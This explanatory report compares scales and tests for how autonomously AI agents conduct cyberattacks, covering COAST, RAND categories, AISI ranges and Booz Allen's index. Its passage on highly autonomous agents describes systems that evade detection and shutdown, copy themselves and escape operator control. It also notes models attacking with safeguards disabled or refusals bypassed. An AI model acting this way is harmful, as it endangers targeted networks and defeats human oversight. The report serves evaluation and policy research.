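Securify treats a tool's capability level as fixed. That is reasonable for a finished product but less so for an AI system, which may gain new capabilities under the same product name if the developer replaces the underlying model or rewrites the scaffold. Securify also acknowledges that its ratings rest on trust, because nobody independently verifies them.

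Securify advises against using COAST to measure danger, because a level does not directly indicate risk. A person who carries out a destructive action by hand is working at CL0 but may cause a catastrophe, and the worm could spread across the world at CL2. A level does not indicate quality either, since a skilled tester with a CL1 tool may find serious flaws that a CL5 system misses.

### One tool on both scales

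In this imaginary example, a hotel chain hires a firm to test its booking network and lets the firm use an AI tool. The table follows the tool through the job.

| What happens | On Mayoral-Vilches's scale | On COAST |
|---|---|---|
| A tester gives the tool a goal, reaching the guest records, and a list of machines it may touch | No effect | Consistent with any level |
| The tool studies the network and chooses where to begin | Ticks for plan and scan | At least CL3 |
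| None of its existing programs can use the flaw it has found, so it writes a new one and runs it against a server | Tick for exploit | CL4 |
| It waits for a tester's approval before taking over an administrator's account | Level 3 at most | Rules out CL5 |
| It reaches the guest records and writes a report, without proposing or making any repairs | No tick for mitigate | No effect |
| **Grade** | **Level 3** | **CL4** |

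The tool's grades on the two six-level scales differ by only one level, but they depend on different facts, and small changes to the tool widen the gap.

| Change to the tool | On Mayoral-Vilches's scale | On COAST |
|---|---|---|
| It no longer waits for approval | Level 3 | CL5 |
| It can no longer write new tools | Level 3 | CL3 |
| It also repairs the flaws, and still waits for approval | Level 4 by its ticks, Level 3 by the rule on required clicks | CL4 |
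| It also repairs the flaws, and no longer waits | Level 4, or Level 5 if it works in all conditions | CL5 |

The first change matters most for safety. Without the pause, the tool can go from a list of machines to the guest records without human help, and it moves to the top of COAST. It stays at Level 3 on Mayoral-Vilches's scale because it still doesn't repair anything. His written description of Level 3 no longer fits, since it includes a person who handles unexpected situations, but Level 3 is the only row with ticks for everything except mitigation. If the developer then adds a module that repairs flaws, the tool rises on Mayoral-Vilches's scale but becomes no more useful to a thief.

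COAST also gives an odd result in the second row, where a version that can't write new programs drops to CL3 even if it gets into just as many hotels with the programs it already has. That could happen if the hotels' networks have old, well-known flaws, as many networks do, because attackers don't need new programs to exploit them.

If the pause is a setting the firm can switch off, COAST gives the original tool two grades from the start, a capability level of CL5 and an operational level of CL4. Mayoral-Vilches does not grade capability and operation separately, so he would have to decide whether to grade the product or the job. He graded XBOW as a product, based on how its makers had used it on one platform.

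### A count of 82 systems

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) uses a shorter scale, on which most hacking systems are already at the top level. It grades 47 offensive and 35 defensive systems from the research literature, including some that appeared in 2026, and leaves out systems that serve both purposes.

| Level | Definition | Offensive | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
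| 0 | Only makes recommendations | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | Assists a human operator | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | Carries out parts of a job, with approval at critical points | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | Plans and carries out tasks end to end, with minimal or no human intervention | 39 | 5 |

In the survey by Shahriar and colleagues, 83% of the offensive systems are at Level 3, compared with 14% of the defensive ones. Their Level 3 differs from Mayoral-Vilches's, which is the middle of his scale. VulnBot, a team of cooperating AI agents for penetration testing, is at Level 3 on both scales. This places it among the most autonomous systems for Shahriar and colleagues, but for Mayoral-Vilches it is semi-automated and needs a person for unusual cases. The survey also cites PentestGPT as an example of the trend towards full autonomy, whereas Mayoral-Vilches, who helped write the paper that introduced it, uses it to illustrate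 Level 2, where a person carries out every action.

COAST is easier to compare with the survey. Systems at CL3 and CL4 seek approval for high-impact actions, so most of them would be at the survey's Level 2. CL5 corresponds to Level 3. The hotel tool would be at Level 2 with its pause and at Level 3 without it, and its ability to write new programs would make no difference. The word "minimal" is imprecise, so one grader might put a system that asked for approval once in a long intrusion at Level 3, while another might put it at Level 2.

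For the 39 systems, "end to end" refers to whatever task the researchers built the system for, not necessarily a full operation. Shahriar and colleagues found 52 papers on discovering vulnerabilities and 50 on exploiting them, but only 13 on what an attacker does after getting in. Two covered staying in the network. Only three covered taking data out, so at most three of the 39 systems could have carried an attack through to the theft of data. A program that only finds flaws in source code can reach Level 3 if nobody helps it, just as a parking feature can reach SAE's Level 4.

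The contrast between attack and defence is real but partly reflects where the systems work. Offensive prototypes often run in sealed test environments, where mistakes do little harm. Mistakes in a working company do more harm, so developers of defensive systems deliberately keep a person in charge. Shahriar and colleagues also report that 17% of the offensive systems and 86% of the defensive ones retain an approval gate. They counted every system below Level 3 as having one, so these figures aren't evidence independent of the levels.

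The levels describe the authority that designers give a system rather than the ability of the model inside it. A Level 1 assistant and a Level 3 agent may run on the same model and differ only in whether a person approves each action. A developer that wants to rate a model before release therefore has to choose a set of permissions and a scaffold, or rate the most autonomous system that someone could reasonably build around the model.

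### Standards that attach duties

Two documents from 2026 tie obligations to autonomy as well as describing it. OWASP's *APTS*, a draft standard from a nonprofit foundation for software security, has four levels for penetration-testing platforms, from L1 "Assisted" to L4 "Autonomous", and 28 requirements on how to manage them. The titles of those requirements, which OWASP lists separately, range from using a single technique, to chaining several within one phase, to completing a whole attack chain, to managing a campaign against many targets without intervention. APTS includes the size of the job in its grading, which neither Mayoral-Vilches nor Securify does. Under COAST, a system that works alone on one small task and one that works alone on a hundred companies could both be CL5.

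The draft requires approval before action at L1 and L2, and calls for containment checks at L3 and L4. It also calls for a human decision before any irreversible action. If that rule applies to L4 platforms too, even an "autonomous" platform under the standard does not reach CL5. No body certifies platforms, and a company may assess its own.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)* (2026) mainly adds outside checks. It is a standard for judging whether a client can rely on the results of an autonomous test. It separately rates how autonomously the system acts and how people collaborate with it, whereas Mayoral-Vilches combines the two into one number. Safety duties increase as autonomy rises, as people take less part, and as the system's actions become harder to reverse. A certificate would cover one tested combination of settings, so a vendor could not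 apply it to every way of running the product.

The standard also forbids treating higher autonomy as a sign of a better test, and a less autonomous system can earn the stronger assurance rating. Serious flaws count only after the evaluator has confirmed them without relying on the system's own report, usually by reproducing them. For XBOW's submissions, an outsider would have had to confirm the flaws, a job that XBOW's own staff did. No one could issue a certificate under the standard when the Cloud Security Alliance published it, because the guide for evaluators did not yet exist.

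## Does a rating of autonomy also need ratings of skill and target?

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. Within a day, the Morris worm had infected several thousand machines, about a tenth of those then on the internet, including some at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Nobody steered it after its release, so its autonomous share was 100%.

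The worm also made no plans. It ran on two makes of computer with certain versions of Unix, and could break in only by methods Morris had written beforehand. It spread so far because computers in 1988 were open by default and had few defences.

A skilled gang that breaks into a fuel company by hand has an autonomous share of zero, so a scale based only on that share would rank the worm above the gang. The worm would rank higher even today, when it would fail against almost any machine, because a failed attack can be as free of human direction as a successful one.

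COAST avoids this result because it puts a worm no higher than CL2. But it doesn't measure how well a system decides, so a system that chooses every step itself can be at CL5 even if it chooses badly. A scale meant to track danger also needs some measure of skill, and it is hard to say how skilled an attacker is without saying what it can break into.

### Longer tasks and larger teams

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, gives a definition that combines ratings of autonomy and sophistication. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published it in March 2026. The paper measures autonomy by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks a system can finish. It measures sophistication using five "operational capacity" categories from the American research organisation RAND, which sort cyber operations by the people and money behind them.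 The staffing and budget figures for each category are upper limits for a single operation.

| Category | Typical operations | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts over several days | 1 | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic professional work over several weeks | 1 | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Operations by crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by states such as Iran and North Korea | 100 | $10 million |
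| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | 1,000 | $1 billion |

To qualify as a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, a system has to reach at least OC3, which means it can do what about ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to $1 million. It must also operate for weeks or months without continuous oversight, so a system as capable as a crime syndicate would not qualify if it needed instructions every day.

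Ee and colleagues chose OC3 partly because attackers at that level can sustain a campaign for months, through every attack stage, and badly damage a well-defended target. Attackers of this class carried out the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. Operations of this size would also interest governments, which could use them for important espionage, for attacks on critical infrastructure, or to gain access to a rival's network before a war. Ee and colleagues insist on full autonomy because a system that needs no operator might escape its operator's control and become an attacker in its own right.

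Because of this worry about lost control, the definition includes abilities that have little to do with breaking into networks. The system must be able to set up its own servers, coordinate copies of itself, obtain computing power and money, avoid detection and shutdown, and improve its own methods. Ee and colleagues recognise that some of these abilities are unnecessary if a criminal rents the servers, although renting leaves a trail for investigators. The definition is therefore stricter than necessary for a rule about misuse.

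The line at OC3 is also less precise than it looks in the table. OC2 ends at one person and OC3 at ten, so it is unclear whether a system equal to a team of three would pass. *When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article drawn from the report, puts the minimum at roughly tens of hackers and at least a million dollars, but a team of twenty hackers would belong in OC4.

Task length and team size measure different things. Ten people working for three months do thirty months of work, whereas Ee and colleagues used a one-month task as a rough target for autonomy and considered six months as an alternative. The figures are compatible if the system runs many copies of itself at once. Task length then describes the longest piece of work that one copy can complete, and team size describes how much work goes on at the same time.

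The length of a task can be a misleading measure of autonomy. A person who took ten minutes to break into each of 3,000 machines would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. The Morris worm did a job of that size in a day by repeating one short task 3,000 times, so a rating based on total length would overstate its autonomy. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by choosing tasks in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

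### The target hidden in the techniques

An attacker's staff and budget used to be a fair guide to its skill, because skill was expensive. SC Media's *Researchers pitch OCCULT for managing AI security threats* quotes researchers at MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, who said that large offensive operations had often needed highly educated operators, teams from several disciplines and a wealthy sponsor. AI has weakened this link. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with humans and found that people without special expertise now have much wider access to offensive capability. A novice with an AI agent may therefore have the staff and budget of OC1 but the abilities of a higher category.

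Ee and colleagues avoid this problem by rating a system by the team it could replace, regardless of who uses it. Someone then has to judge which team that is. The paper's appendix offers some help by matching attack techniques to the lowest category of attacker likely to succeed with them.

| Technique | Lowest category |
|---|---|
| Using exposed passwords and other credentials | OC3 |
| Exploiting known flaws that the owner has not completely fixed | OC3 |
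| Turning limited access into wider access | OC3 |
| Finding and exploiting a zero-day | OC4 |
| Keeping access over a long period | OC4 |

The appendix does not quite fit the definition. Ee and colleagues require a highly autonomous agent to keep its access to a network for weeks or longer, which is an OC4 technique, but they set the minimum at OC3. Applying the appendix strictly would raise the minimum, which by RAND's figures could mean a team ten times as large. The appendix also makes a rating of whole operations depend partly on component skills, because a test of zero-day discovery counts as evidence for OC4.

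The categories in the appendix also depend on the target, since they describe what attackers could probably do to an average technology company with ordinary, widely available security. The same technique takes less skill against a weaker target. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, describes a widespread attack in February 2026 in which a low-skilled person used several commercial AI services. The attacker got into several devices with passwords stolen in past incidents. The appendix classes the use of exposed passwords as an OC3 technique, but an amateur could succeed here because the devices had weak passwords and no second login check.

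The same level of autonomy is more alarming against a stronger target. Booz Allen Hamilton reported in August 2026 that a leading model could carry out every attack stage against a real network by itself. That result would be far more alarming if the model could do the same to a central bank's network, and not only to a dentist's. Claude Mythos Preview did well in one simulated network but struggled in a hardened one, and a rating of its autonomy alone would have to leave out one of those results or combine the two.

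### Reasoning, tools and kinds of use

Skill can be divided further into reasoning and tool use. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) provides guiding questions for governments that need to prepare for AI systems able to plan and execute offensive operations. Because planning takes reasoning and execution takes tools, a rating could grade these two skills separately, alongside autonomy.

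A system needs autonomy, tools and reasoning ability to run a sophisticated attack without an operator. The Morris worm was highly autonomous and had a few built-in tools, but it could not reason about what it found. A chatbot may reason well about how a company's network is structured, but it cannot act on the network without tools. An ordinary vulnerability scanner is a good tool but has little ability to interpret its results. If a system lacks one of the three, either a person makes up for it, using time they could have spent on another attack, or the attack proceeds without it, as the worm's did.

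The three dimensions also depend on different people. A model's reasoning comes mainly from the company that trained it, while its tools come from whoever built the scaffold. Its autonomy depends partly on the permissions a user grants. A criminal who downloads a model can therefore raise its ratings for tool use and autonomy in an afternoon without changing the model. If a company publishes one combined score before release, readers can't tell how much of it a user could change.

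An attacker can also use the same AI system in different ways. MITRE's evaluation framework, OCCULT, covers both AI that attacks autonomously and AI that assists a person, according to Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*. In *OCCULT*, Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) wanted to move away from all-or-nothing tests, such as capture-the-flag challenges, and to tie results to the tactics of real attackers.

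Three very different benchmarks demonstrate the approach. One uses multiple-choice questions to test what a model knows about offensive operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, was the first model in these tests to answer more than 90% of them correctly. Another has models act as attackers in CyberLayer, MITRE's simulation of cyber operations. Meta's Llama models and Mistral's Mixtral models did markedly better in it than earlier models.

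A good quiz score does not show that a model can act on what it knows. Suppose a model scores 90% on questions about how intruders avoid detection, but avoids detection in only 20% of its attempts as an agent. Separate scores would be more informative than the average of 55%, which understates how much the model could help a criminal who only wants advice and overstates how well it avoids detection itself.

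Conversely, AI sometimes does a narrow task almost entirely by itself. GAO reports that in June 2026 an attacker had built a laboratory in which several AI agents looked for new techniques in security research, tried them against security products in test environments and reported the results. The agents worked on malware and never had to enter a victim's network. If people then used the malware by hand, the AI had a great deal of autonomy in one stage of the attack and perhaps none in the others.

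A grid can record such cases, with kinds of use along one side and attack stages along the other. But two kinds of use and seven stages make 14 cells, and few people could compare two such grids and say which model was more dangerous.

### Two systems without a clear order

Imagine two AI systems, Magpie and Lynx. Magpie works alone for a month at a time but can break into only poorly protected networks. Lynx finds zero-days and can break into a bank, but every few hours it stops and waits for a skilled person to choose its next move.

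| Target | Magpie | Lynx |
|---|---|---|
| Small clinic with old, unrepaired flaws | Gets in without help | Gets in, with a human decision every few hours |
| Well-defended bank | Fails, with or without help | Gets in, with a human decision every few hours |

Magpie is more autonomous and Lynx is more skilled, so neither clearly outranks the other. To do so, a system must rate at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order because it can leave some pairs unranked.

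Adding dimensions tends to leave more pairs without an order. If the dimensions were unrelated and ties never happened, the probability that one of two randomly chosen systems outranked the other on all n dimensions would be

P = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ.

That is one half for two dimensions, one quarter for three and one sixteenth for five. In practice the dimensions are related. A better model often improves on several of them at once, so it is easier to rank above its predecessor.

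Improving one quality of an attack, though, can weaken another. In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) draw on Lennart Maschmeyer's "subversive trilemma", his argument that an attacker who gains speed, intensity or control tends to lose some of the other two. An attacker who hurries, for instance, may achieve less and risk more mistakes. Where this holds, many operations can't be clearly ranked against each other, because each is better in a different respect. Bahrami and colleagues argue that AI is loosening the constraint, which they trace largely to the limits of human operators. If they are right, operations run by AI may be easier to rank than those run by people.

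Anyone who ranks systems in a single order has to decide how to combine their ratings. Suppose evaluators score each system out of 5, and Magpie gets 5 for autonomy and 2 for skill, while Lynx gets 3 for autonomy and 4 for skill.

| How the marks are combined | Magpie | Lynx | Higher system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two | 3.5 | 3.5 | Tie |
| Lowest mark | 2 | 3 | Lynx |
| Autonomy first, with skill to break ties | 5 | 3 | Magpie |

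If autonomy has a weight of w and skill has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are:

Magpie: 5w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 3w

Lynx: 3w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − w

Magpie and Lynx tie when w, the weight on autonomy, is one half. Magpie ranks first if the weight is 51% and Lynx does if it is 49%, and a designer would find it hard to defend either figure over the other.

Averaging also assumes that all steps on a scale are equal, which fits RAND's categories poorly. The maximum budget rises tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. Treating those steps as equal assumes that both budget increases add the same amount of danger, which the data neither confirm nor rule out.

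The case for taking the lowest mark is stronger, since a system that lacks one necessary ability cannot finish the job alone. The definition of a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent works in much the same way. Ee and colleagues note that if such an agent needs a baseline in every ability, it becomes feasible only when the slowest-improving ability reaches that baseline. This is a sensible way to identify a system that needs no human help, but it misses other systems worth worrying about. Magpie would fail the definition for lack of skill, yet it could rob hundreds of clinics. Lynx, which would fail for lack of autonomy, could rob a bank with one or two people assisting it. Ee and colleagues accept that less capable systems can change the threat.

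The right weights also depend on what the attacker wants. Bahrami and colleagues observe that the spies who stole American government personnel files in 2015 needed to succeed only once, whereas military commanders need effects they can time and repeat. A spy agency with plenty of skilled staff might prefer Lynx because it can spare someone to make the decisions, while a small gang might prefer Magpie.

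Stating the target helps more than adjusting the weights. Magpie needs less human help than Lynx against the clinic, and only Lynx gets into the bank. Each row of the table gives a clear order for the two systems, which disappears only when someone combines the rows. SAE reports a driving level together with the conditions it applies to, and a cyber rating could do the same. It could describe Magpie as "no human help against small organisations with unrepaired flaws; unable to enter a well-defended bank".

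Such a rating needs standard classes of target, and it needs a date because defences change. Regulators still have to decide which targets matter most. A country with a few well-defended banks and thousands of poorly defended clinics may have good reason to fear Magpie more.

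## How do testers measure how far an AI gets without help?

To gather evidence for a rating such as "no human help against small organisations with unrepaired flaws", testers usually give an AI agent a target and a goal, then leave it alone until it succeeds, gives up or runs out of budget. RAND has also run an experiment in which people were given AI tools. According to Sperisen and colleagues, participants struggled even with the help of 2025 language models, and their improvement was statistically insignificant. Testing an agent alone can't show how much a model helps people, so a model that does badly alone may still be useful to a gang.

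Nobody helps the agent during the test, so its autonomy is always at the maximum. The tests measure how far the agent gets, or how hard a job it can finish. In COAST's terms, the results are evidence about a capability level. Working out who did what in a real attack is a separate problem for investigators.

### Progress through a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds cyber ranges for this purpose. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps and ends with the theft of data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the whole attack, according to the estimate in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading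 Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The agent starts with access to the network. It has standard hacking tools and a simple scaffold, in which the model reasons, acts, looks at the result and repeats. Testers limit the number of tokens it can use, which are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are Chinese models.

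With a budget of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. An attacker can buy that improvement without any skill, so the number of steps means little unless the token budget is also given.

Claude Mythos Preview achieved the first full completions in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes later tests in which a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done that before, including the earlier version of Mythos Preview, so a result applies only to the version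 tested.

Ten attempts per model are too few to rank Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 firmly. If the two were equally good, chance alone would split nine successes in twenty runs at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time.

Neither range had active defenders. AISI noted in July 2026 that its ranges also had no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a noisy agent could score as well as a stealthy one.

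### A harder range

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It imitates the network of a firm that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no weak route planted for the attacker to find. AISI published the first results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
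|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that people spent five months building the network, not attacking it, though some news coverage contrasted those months with the model's five hours. Twelve successes in a row don't prove a 100% success rate, because a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of the same streak.

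How the models succeeded is at least as informative as the score. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. A system that makes new tools for a target and does not ask for permission meets both of COAST's conditions for CL5.

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but nobody, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists other ways it was easier or simpler than a real company. The testers had turned off one Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. The models also only had to gain administrative control of the research systems, and did not have to steal anything or stay hidden afterwards.

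A mistake in the setup also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, though they had no passwords. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can move through a network once inside, but weaker evidence that they can break in. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting inside the network and starting outside it separately.

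AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for its tests. At the median price, the $1,000 that RAND allots to an amateur would pay for five successful runs by GPT-6.2 Astra. An amateur might not get those results, though, because OpenAI released that model with tighter safeguards and gives fuller access only to users it has vetted.

Thesis9 reports that AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the model might improve them. That is fair for networks like Zero Energy, but the models could do worse against a company whose security team is watching.

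A model with a perfect record in one range can also fail many challenges elsewhere. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had not found, but it failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of those in the top category.

### Why one step is not worth the same as another

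An average number of steps may not show how often a model completes the whole attack, which is the result that matters most. Suppose one model completes 16 steps of The Last Ones in every run, while another completes no steps in half its runs and all 32 in the rest. Both average 16 steps, but only the second model ever steals the data, which it does in half its runs.

Some steps are also much harder than others, and a model that fails a hard one can't reach the steps after it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones through step 11, then stalled. AISI could not tell from the data whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next steps or could no longer sustain a long plan. The score also doesn't show how many of the remaining 21 steps the model could have completed if someone had helped it past the obstacle.

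Even when every step is easy, a long chain is hard to finish. If a system succeeds at each step with probability p, its chance of completing n steps is

P = pⁿ.

If an AI completes each of twenty steps with 95% reliability, its chance of completing all twenty is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This calculation assumes that success or failure at one step doesn't affect the chances at another, and that the AI cannot recover from an error.

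| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 3% |
| 95% | 36% | 19% |
| 98% | 67% | 52% |
| 99% | 82% | 72% |

Small gains in reliability per step therefore produce large gains in completed attacks. On the same assumptions, GPT-5.5's 3 completions in 10 correspond to about 96.3% reliability per step, and Mythos Preview's 6 in 10 to about 98.4%. The two models would look nearly identical in a test of single steps, although Mythos Preview completed twice as many attacks.

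Neither assumption is very realistic. Agents in a range notice many of their errors and try again. If an agent could retry each failed step once, with the same 95% chance of success, its chance of completing a step would rise to 99.75%, and its chance of completing all twenty would rise from 36% to 95%. But a second attempt helps that much only if the first failed by bad luck. An agent that doesn't understand a piece of software will probably fail again for the same reason.

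Human help can also matter more when some steps are harder than others. Suppose one system always passes nineteen steps of an attack but passes the twentieth only 36% of the time, while another passes each of the twenty steps 95% of the time. Both have about a 36% chance of finishing. If a person who never fails takes over one step, the first system's chance rises to 100% if that is the hard step, while the second system's rises only to about 38%. A test without human help would score the two systems about the same, even though a human partner could help the first far more.

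Defenders could undo much of the benefit of retrying, because each failed attempt gives them another chance to notice the intruder. By the same formula, if a security team had a 5% chance of spotting and removing the intruder at each of twenty steps, a system that never made a mistake would still finish only 36% of the time. Nobody knows the real chance of detection at a typical company, but in a test range with no defenders it is zero.

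### Stage scores from a network's own logs

For its Cyber Weapon Index, Booz Allen Hamilton grouped dozens of steps into seven stages instead of counting each step. The firm had 18 American and Chinese models attack a live test network. Each model controlled a real machine and issued one command at a time, with no human help and no scaffold beyond the means to issue commands. The testers checked each model's progress against network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors, so an unverified claim of a break-in earned no credit.

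| Stage | What the model does | Furthest stage for | Models that got at least this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | 0 | At least 17 |
| Initial access | Gets into the network | 6 | 17 |
| Foothold | Secures a stable presence there | 1 | 11 |
| Credential access | Obtains passwords or other credentials | 2 | 10 |
| Privilege escalation | Gains higher-level permissions | 0 | 8 |
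| Lateral movement | Moves to other machines | 4 | 8 |
| Objective | Takes administrative control of the network | 4 | 4 |

The last column assumes that the models passed through the stages in order. The eighteenth model, Qwen3-Coder, never got in.

Booz Allen's stages differ from those of Hutchins and colleagues. The list omits the preparation and delivery of harmful code and divides the work inside the network more finely. It also ends with control of the network, whereas The Last Ones ends with stolen data. "Five of seven stages" would therefore mean different things on the two lists. The stages also vary in difficulty. All eight models that reached privilege escalation went on to other machines, but four of them then failed to take control of the network.

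The index combines a stage score with a score for finding flaws in software:

CWI = (VRS + KCAS) / 2

The index gives equal weight to the Vulnerability Research Score (VRS) and the Kill Chain Attainment Score (KCAS), a choice that matters to the dispute over skills and operations. Claude Mythos ranked first, with a VRS of 74 and a KCAS of 86, for an index of 80. Grok-4.5 ranked second, with scores of 43 and 55, for an index of 49.

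For the flaw-finding score, models examined two pieces of compiled software without access to the source code. One was a small program with a planted flaw, and the other was a large, widely used kind of component with a real, unpublished flaw. Only advanced Anthropic models found the real flaw, and only Claude Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. Booz Allen reports that models of every origin scored near the maximum on the planted flaw. That is hard to reconcile with the overall flaw-finding score of zero that 8 of the 18 models received.

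The stage score alone does not show how far a model got. The testers ran each model repeatedly, both with a stolen employee login and without one, and the score covers both conditions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all scored 34, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash got no further than initial access, Qwen3.5-397B reached credential access, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached lateral movement, which means it moved through the network.

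The number of models that can complete an intrusion depends on what counts as success. Four models reached the objective, but Booz Allen credits only Claude Mythos with the full attack, because it took control in every attempt when it had a login and was the only model to succeed without one. A rule that counts a single success, like the lowest floor in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, might include four models, while a rule that requires reliability would include one.

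Testing models without a scaffold makes the comparison fair, but Booz Allen's own warning about judging models in isolation also applies to its index. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that a Claude Sonnet model, which had ranked 15th, rivalled Claude Mythos when the testers gave it an attack scaffold. "Unaided" in this index thus meant without supporting software as well as without people. Only the absence of people bears on autonomy, because an agent with a good scaffold can still work entirely alone.

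A model may also score low because it refused a task. One general OpenAI model refused a task that involved stealth, while a related model tuned for security work carried it out. A criminal who bypassed the refusal, or used a model that would not refuse, would not be limited to the level in the table.

Booz Allen, which sells cyber services, announced the index on 2 September in the same press release that introduced Guile, its tool for defending against autonomous AI attackers (Booz Allen, 2026). The firm reports that its "counter-AI" methods, which include deceiving the attacking model, cut attackers' success by more than 95%. If that is right, the test network's ordinary defences made the models look far more dangerous than they would against a prepared defender. But the firm is the source of both this claim and the alarming results that make its product attractive. Scoring from logs makes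 it harder to exaggerate what the models did, but the firm was still free to choose the network, the stages and the weights.

The first rankings are out of date. Booz Allen Hamilton reissued the report with an addendum that replaces them where noted, and now keeps the index online (Booz Allen, 2026). The 28 October update covers 30 models.

| | First edition | 28 October update |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 18 | 30 |
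| Models credited with the full attack | 1 | 3 |
| First place | Claude Mythos | Claude Opus 5 |
| Highest stage score for a Chinese model | 47 | 70 |

Claude Opus 5 took full control of the network in every attempt, with and without a login. The first edition had predicted that most models could carry out the full attack within six months. By late October, three of the 30 could, with several months left before the prediction came due. Booz Allen also marks models that refused to attack without special authorisation from their developers, including Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8, so the newer table shows ability for some models and willingness for others.

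### Task length

Ranges and stage scores depend on one particular network. Time horizons are an attempt at a more general measure. Testers collect many tasks, record or estimate how long a skilled person needs for each, and find the length at which an AI system's success rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50%. They fit a curve to the results, which in a common form is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

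Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time t, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and b sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. Requiring a higher success rate gives a much shorter horizon. If b is 1, a system with a three-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a horizon of only 45 minutes at 80%.

Peters (2025) describes in *extending cyber task horizons* how he applied a method from METR, a nonprofit that measures time horizons for software work, to five sets of hacking tasks in June 2025. He estimated that the best models of the time had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, later tested tasks with ten professional security experts and estimated that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of roughly three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months,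 safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026, for models since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, for models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, for models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

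AISI's 4.7 months is an estimate of how quickly the 80% horizon was growing before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both substantially exceeded the trend. AISI could not say whether the two models marked the start of a faster trend. It had fitted the original trend to only a few models, but leaving out any one of them kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

The tests had also become too easy for a curve to show where some models begin to fail. AISI's suite contained six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and all six once AISI lifted the token limit.

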